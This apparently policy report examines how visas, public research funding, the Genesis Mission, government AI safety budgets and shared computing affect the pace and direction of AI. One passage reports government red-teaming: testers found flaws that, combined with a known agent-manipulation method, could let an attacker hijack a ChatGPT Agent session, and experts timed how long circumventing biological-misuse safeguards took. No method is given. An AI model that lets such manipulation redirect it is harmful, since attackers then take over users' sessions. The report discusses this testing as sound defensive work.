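Researchers seem to achieve more in some places than in others. Marta Prato's *The Global Race for Talent* (2025) examines inventors who moved between Europe and the United States. Their patenting rose by 33 percent a year after they moved, and their former collaborators at home also patented more. In her model, doubling the H-1B programme raises long-run growth in both the United States and Europe by 4 percent of its existing rate. Inventors may move because their careers are about to improve, so the gain from moving itself could be smaller.

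Computing power should strengthen this effect in AI. The United States has added about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022 but has fewer of the NeurIPS authors, so it has added nearly nine times as much per top researcher. This ratio is crude, because Chinese developers also rent chips abroad and most authors never use a large cluster. Still, a researcher who moves to America can usually run more experiments, so open visas probably speed up AI worldwide as well as lengthening the American lead. People who want the United States ahead would welcome both effects, but anyone who wants all countries to slow down would have to decide whether a longer American lead is worth faster progress overall.

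### If AI does the research

Automation could reduce the value of human talent, and with it the importance of visas. Suppose a company with 1,000 researchers loses 20 of them to a visa rule. If AI agents do equally good work equivalent to that of another 9,000 people, the company loses 0.2 percent of its research effort instead of 2 percent. But if agents only carry out experiments that people choose, each researcher directs agents doing the work of nine people, so the company still loses 2 percent, or more if the 20 had unusually good judgement about what to try.

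Computing power may become the tighter limit in either case, because agents need chips both to run and to carry out experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure whether researchers and computing power can replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. One version of their analysis found that they can. Another, which allowed for the rising cost of experiments on the largest models, found that adding more of one helps little without more of the other. The data come from before agents did much research, so they can't show whether computing power will be the tighter limit.

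If the first version is right, the United States, which has plenty of chips, could use them to replace the researchers its visa rules keep out. China, which has more people but fewer chips, would lose part of its advantage. Visa policy would then matter most in the next few years, while people still make most of the important choices.

### Safety researchers

The NeurIPS and DeepSeek counts don't separate safety researchers from other AI researchers, so they can't show whether visa rules affect the two groups differently. The safety field is small, which suggests that each researcher matters more to it. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. If a visa rule kept 30 of them from their work, the field would lose 5 percent of its people, while 30 people would be less than 0.3 percent of the authors in the Carnegie Endowment's sample.

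When a safety researcher moves abroad, the world also loses less than the country she leaves, because developers everywhere can use what she publishes. But she may lose contact with the newest unreleased models and the people training them. Visa rules would therefore do less harm to safety if frontier developers gave researchers abroad secure access to those models. Where developers don't, a government that wants safer AI has good reason to let safety researchers in quickly, even if it restricts others.

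## Whether public research money changes the pace or direction of AI

Governments paid for much of the early research behind modern AI, but companies now build nearly all the leading models. Unless a government runs its own laboratory, it can use research funding to influence AI only from outside those companies.

### How much of the science budget goes to AI

The US government spent about $192 billion on research and development of all kinds in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). Just over 1 percent of that was mainly for AI. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) estimates the AI share at $2.36 billion, up from $2.24 billion in 2024.

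Those sums cover research whose main subject is AI. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, calls this "core AI" and separately counts the AI part of research in other fields, such as robotics. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.83 billion for core AI, or $2.8 billion with the AI research in other fields included. The request would have cut core AI research by 22 percent from 2025, compared with a 33 percent cut to federal computing research as a whole. Comparing the $2.8 billion with the 2025 figure for core AI alone gives a misleading 19 percent rise.

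The label matters even more at the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major funder of computer science at American universities. Its 2026 budget request proposed $655 million for AI, 3 percent more than in 2024, while cutting the whole agency by 57 percent and its computer science directorate by 65 percent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Yet the National Science and Technology Council shows NSF's funding for core AI research falling by a quarter, from $550 million to $412 million. Both can be right if the $655 million includes AI work in other fields. That work would then have to grow from about $86 million to $243 million, even though most of those fields would lose more than half their money. Some of the growth would probably have come from relabeling existing projects as AI.

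Congress rejected most of the cuts and reduced NSF's budget by only 3.4 percent, to $8.75 billion. The administration then proposed a 55 percent cut for 2027. This time even NSF's AI research would lose 32 percent, according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. House appropriators have backed a 20 percent cut to the agency, while a Senate draft would give it a modest increase (McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*). Congress has until 11 December to agree on funding or extend the current stopgap.

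Universities don't necessarily receive the money Congress approves. In July, lawmakers asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in delayed NSF grants, and he said he wasn't aware of the details, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Money has also shifted within the agency. Widder (2026), in *IMHO*, calculates that NSF's main research account was the same size in 2026 as in 2024, but combined funding for its six traditional research directorates, including computer science, fell 16 percent. Funding for a directorate that promotes new technology and partnerships with business rose 46 percent.

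### New and old money in the Genesis Mission

The largest recent funding announcement is for the Genesis Mission, the AI-for-science programme. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes commitments from more than 15 agencies but gives no breakdown by agency or year. Kratsios told Congress that the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that federal science funding would fall overall in 2027. Most of the $5 billion therefore appears to be redirected from existing science funding.

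Separate announcements account for a little over half of it.

| Commitment | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | $1.5 billion | 2026 and 2027 |
| NSF laboratories that AI can operate remotely | $400 million | Four years |
| Energy Department's AI platform | $320 million | Not stated |
| Energy Department's first call for projects | $293 million | Up to three years |
| NSF data centres and datasets | $183 million | Not stated |

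The defence and NSF figures come from Skinner (2026), writing for the research-policy group SSTI. Most of the defence money, $1.3 billion, is for 2027, so it depends on budgets that Congress hasn't passed. Skinner also writes that the 278 projects selected in July will share up to $5 billion. That can't be right, because they would average $18 million each and the largest award on offer was $15 million. MeriTalk's *DOE Announces First 278 Genesis Mission Projects* instead connects them to the $293 million call that the Energy Department opened in March.

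IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission* found that the department paid for most of its awards from its regular budget, partly by continuing work it already funded. The clearest new money came from the 2025 tax and spending law, which gave the department $150 million for civilian AI in science and $115 million for its nuclear weapons agency. Together, these are about 5 percent of $5 billion.

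The administration also requested $1.2 billion for 2027 for a new Energy Department office for AI and quantum computing, mainly to support three AI supercomputers. This money would also have been redirected, in this case from hydrogen projects, and the same request would have cut the department's Office of Science by 13 percent (Zhang 2026, *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*). Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion, and a Senate draft caps Genesis Mission work at about $468 million (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Darío Gil, who leads the mission, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

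The White House listed 18 challenges for the mission, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and the design of nuclear weapons parts. None concerns the control of AI systems, but two could affect the race indirectly. Better chip design would speed up AI, and earlier detection of biological threats would limit the damage from one kind of misuse.

### China, Europe and the companies

Figures for other governments are much less certain. China doesn't publish a total for AI research. In 2019, CSET estimated that the Chinese government had spent between $2 billion and $8.4 billion on it in 2018, including military work, but CSET had little confidence in the exact range. The $184 billion that Chinese guidance funds put into AI companies is not comparable to research funding, because those funds buy shares and expect a return.

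The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its research and digital programmes, and national governments add their own money. Stanford HAI counts about $3.7 billion in European public AI contracts from 2013 to 2024, of which Britain awarded $1.6 billion, Germany $505 million and France $320 million. That total overstates research spending by including ordinary purchases of AI products, but it also omits many grants.

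| Government | Public money for AI research | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2.4 billion in 2025 | Leaves out AI work in other fields and perhaps secret programmes |
| China | $2–8.4 billion in 2018 | Old, and estimated from indirect evidence |
| European Commission | About €1 billion a year | Leaves out national governments; includes some spending on adoption |

All three are small compared with what companies spend. The federal government's core AI research budget for 2025 was less than 0.8 percent of what American companies expected to put into AI infrastructure that year. Much of that infrastructure serves customers, so research spending is a fairer comparison. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, more than twice the federal government's funding for core AI research that year.

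### What public research does to productivity

The effect of public research is hard to measure because governments often change research budgets for reasons that also affect the economy. For example, a recession might lead Congress to cut research funding and also slow productivity growth, even if neither change caused the other.

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens tried to get around this problem in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023). They read the history of every large change since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies and kept the changes that were not responses to the state of the economy. They then tracked innovation and business productivity over the next 15 years. Increases in non-military research led to more innovation and higher productivity. In a later version of the paper, they estimated a return of 140 to 210 percent, meaning that an extra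 dollar of accumulated public research eventually raised business output by $1.40 to $2.10 a year. They found no such clear gain from military research.

Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen were more positive about military research in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (2019), which used data on industries in rich countries and on French companies. To isolate the effect of public money, they used changes in defence budgets that came from wars and changes of government rather than from any one industry's prospects. Public money drew in private money instead of replacing it, and when public research funding for an industry rose by 10 percent, companies in that industry raised their own research spending by around 5 percent.

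That result doesn't apply directly to AI. Ten percent of the federal core AI budget is about $240 million. If companies spend $100 billion a year on AI research, a 5 percent increase in their spending would be $5 billion, or $21 for each added public dollar. It would be unreasonable to expect that much, because the industries in the study didn't have private budgets dozens of times larger than the public ones.

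Moretti and colleagues also found that public research in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad. So even if a bigger American budget did speed up AI, foreign competitors would get some of the gain, and the United States would extend its lead by less than it advanced.

Other economists doubt that public money adds as much research as it appears to. Austan Goolsbee argued in 1998 that much of it raises scientists' pay, because it takes years to train more of them. He calculated that ignoring this could make public research look 30 to 50 percent more effective than it is. The problem should be worse in AI, where companies already compete for a few thousand people. A grant that lets a university hire a leading researcher away from Google adds little to the field's total effort, though it may change what that person works on.

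*The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* (2023), by Ashish Arora and colleagues, also points to the importance of trained people. It used budget changes caused by shifts in the party makeup of congressional subcommittees to study how companies respond to public science. Established companies hardly responded to new university knowledge alone. They benefited from hiring scientists with new doctorates, while university inventions tended to replace their own research. If AI companies behave the same way, public money affects the pace of AI mostly by training people, and the harm from cuts would appear slowly. Liu quotes Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, as saying that a lack of funding had led the computer science department to limit its recruitment to three graduate researchers.

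### Too slow for the race?

The Energy Department chose its first Genesis projects about four months after inviting applications, which is fast for a government. But its larger awards run for three years, and many of their results will arrive in 2029. A doctoral student who starts on a grant in 2027 will probably finish in about 2032. In Fieldhouse and Mertens's data, the clearest productivity gains came roughly 8 to 15 years after Congress approved the money, which for the 2027 budget means between 2035 and 2042.

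The takeoff in Gan's race model lasts 18 months. If it began in January 2028, it would end before today's three-year projects finished. On that schedule, general research grants made now could hardly affect the pace of the race, and economists' high estimates of the return on research funding would be irrelevant to it.

The lag matters less if the race is long, as Jeffrey Ding expects. He describes it as a contest to spread AI through the economy. AI may also shorten the lag by doing more of the research. Some public spending works quickly, since a government can buy computing time or hire people to test an existing model within months. This is one reason to treat safety testing separately from basic science.

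### How neural networks reached the companies

The history of neural networks, the technology behind today's leading models, shows that long-term public funding can achieve a lot but can take decades to do so. The US Navy's research office supported Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early network demonstrated in 1958 that could learn to sort simple images. Interest fell after critics showed how little such simple networks could do. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of backpropagation, a method for calculating how to adjust each connection in a network with several layers. They thanked the Navy's research office and a private foundation for support.

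Hinton moved to Toronto the next year. From 2004, a Canadian research institute with public funding supported a small group that included him, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network trained on two chips made for video games. Their training images came from ImageNet, a collection Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had built with some NSF support. Google bought the three researchers' new company within months.

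The contest came 26 years after the 1986 paper and 54 years after the perceptron. The delay was partly due to a lack of computing power and data, which more grants in 1990 could not easily have provided. Private companies supplied the chips and also supported some of the research during the wait. LeCun spent many of those years at AT&T, where he built networks that read handwritten cheques. It is therefore hard to say how much later deep learning would have arrived without public money. There is a stronger case that public funders affected the direction of AI by sustaining an approach most researchers had given up on.

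The benefits didn't stay in the country that funded the research, though. Research that the US Navy had supported continued in Canada and then moved to a company in California. Similarly, in biology, IFP notes that Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US Energy Department lab, started the collection that became the Protein Data Bank. London-based Google DeepMind later used that public archive to train AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

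### What governments pay for AI safety research

Britain runs the best-funded public effort on AI safety. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) has reported a budget of about £66 million a year and gives out part of it in grants. Other programmes are smaller or spread over more years.

| Programme | Funding | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| AISI (Britain) | About £66 million a year | Tests models and studies safeguards |
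| The Alignment Project, led by AISI | £27 million in total, some of it private | Grants for research on controlling AI systems |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, a British research agency) | £59 million over several years | Mathematical guarantees about what AI systems will do |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Research on the risks of advanced AI |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF) | $20 million, some of it private | University research on making AI systems reliably safe |

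The United States doesn't report a total for AI safety research. The National Science and Technology Council breaks down AI spending by agency, not by purpose. Its figures put the core AI research budget of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) at $47 million in 2025. That is a rough upper limit on safety research spending at CAISI, the part of NIST that tests frontier models for the US government. The White House's 2027 budget request would cut NIST by $993 million, according to *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding* (Buntz, 2026), but CAISI would not necessarily lose money.

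Frontier developers don't publish what they spend on safety either. Gan's model assumes that racing companies devote 5 percent of their computing power to it. If OpenAI had done so in 2024, it would have spent about $250 million, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its research computing costs. AISI's yearly budget is about $90 million. On these rough numbers, public funding is much closer to company spending in safety than in AI generally. One government institute spends about a third as much as a leading company might spend on computing for safety, whereas federal spending on AI research is less than a hundredth of companies' infrastructure spending.

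The Alignment Project shows the same contrast. If employing a researcher costs £150,000 a year, its £27 million pays for 180 years of work, equal to 30 percent of the annual work of the estimated 600 full-time technical safety researchers. American companies planned to spend about the same amount on AI infrastructure every hour in 2025.

### What the safety money has produced

The best evidence that government testing makes products safer comes from OpenAI. In September 2025 the company reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known method of manipulating AI agents could have taken control of the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI had also sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological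 misuse. OpenAI's own testers might have found some of these problems later, but users were protected sooner because governments had paid for the testing.

AISI has also published Inspect, free software that companies and other governments use to test models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's experts needed about ten minutes to get around the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get around the second's. The developer deserves most of the credit for that improvement, but without outside tests the public would have to rely on the developer's own claims about it.

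Public money has produced fewer results in making much more capable systems safe than in finding flaws in products, which is easier. The Alignment Project awarded its first grants only in 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. ARIA is seeking mathematical guarantees, which no one has achieved for a general-purpose AI model.

There is little sign so far that companies cut their own safety research when public money arrives. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, although it might have spent that money on safety anyway. Company funding can also be unreliable for reasons unrelated to public money. In 2023 OpenAI promised a new safety team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. It disbanded the team less than a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share.

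Government priorities change as well. Britain renamed its institute in February 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and the US government dropped "Safety" from its own institute's name a few months later. The Trump administration has proposed a rule that would let political appointees, rather than expert reviewers, decide which research receives federal grants. Kratsios defends the proposal as a way to fund bolder ideas, while thousands of scientists have objected. The rule would make it easier for each new president to move money towards or away from AI safety.

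### Does safety research speed up AI?

A grant meant to make AI safer can also make it more capable. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give the kinds of answers people chose when comparing its earlier ones. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind presented it as a way to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down, such as getting a simulated robot to do a backflip. Five years later it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, which intensified the commercial race.

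Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, has replied that companies would soon have found it or a substitute, so the research sped up progress only a little. He is not a neutral judge, but his claim is plausible, because a company that wants to sell a chatbot has a strong incentive to make it follow instructions. The same incentive weakens the case for paying for such work with public money, since a grant adds little safety if companies would do the work anyway.

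*Safetywashing* (2024), by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared dozens of models' scores on safety tests with their general ability and found that many of the safety scores rose almost automatically as models became more capable. Scores on a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, for instance, closely followed general ability, while resistance to some kinds of misuse did not. A funder that wants to change the direction of AI without raising its pace could therefore favour problems on which more capable models do no better, or do worse. This criterion is imperfect, because a method can meet it today and still help build stronger models later.

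Companies may also respond to better safety research by developing AI faster, which in Gan's example would cancel a quarter of the benefit. On that estimate, safety grants are still worth making unless the research itself speeds up AI enough to cancel the rest.

### Does public computing change what academics study?

Academics who can't afford large models have to study small ones or rely on the access companies give them. Partly for this reason, governments have started to share computing power with researchers. In the United States, NSF leads a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computers, data and models. NSF describes the pilot as a proof of concept for a permanent national facility.

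NSF reports that it has also put $75 million into a project led by the Allen Institute for AI to build fully open models for science, and that the chipmaker Nvidia has contributed $77 million. The combined $152 million is less than a third of what Abecassis and colleagues projected a single leading training run would cost in 2025, which was $500 million. The project can therefore give academics a good model to examine closely, but not a frontier model.

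A smaller grant, about $9 million from NSF to a group at Northeastern University, is aimed more directly at safety questions. It funds the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers elsewhere examine and change the internal workings of large open models over the internet. Without it, many of them would need their own expensive chips, so it probably makes more studies possible.

There is less evidence about academics in general, and it is mixed. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic teams rarely built the largest models anymore and tended to work on topics that need less computing. A lack of computing power could explain their choice of topics, but they may also find those topics more interesting or expect companies to get results first on the others.

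CSET's survey of more than 400 AI researchers, published in 2023, suggests that computing power was not the main obstacle for most of them. They said they would be more likely to spend extra money on hiring than on computing. The survey took place before ChatGPT and the large increase in training costs that followed, so its findings may no longer hold for researchers who study the biggest models. It still suggests that free computing time would do little for a department that can't pay its graduate students.

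NSF could learn more by comparing researchers who narrowly won computing time on the national resource with those who narrowly missed it. If the winners later published more work on large models or on safety than those who missed out, the access probably changed their choices. If both groups published similar papers, the government would have made existing plans cheaper without changing the direction of research.
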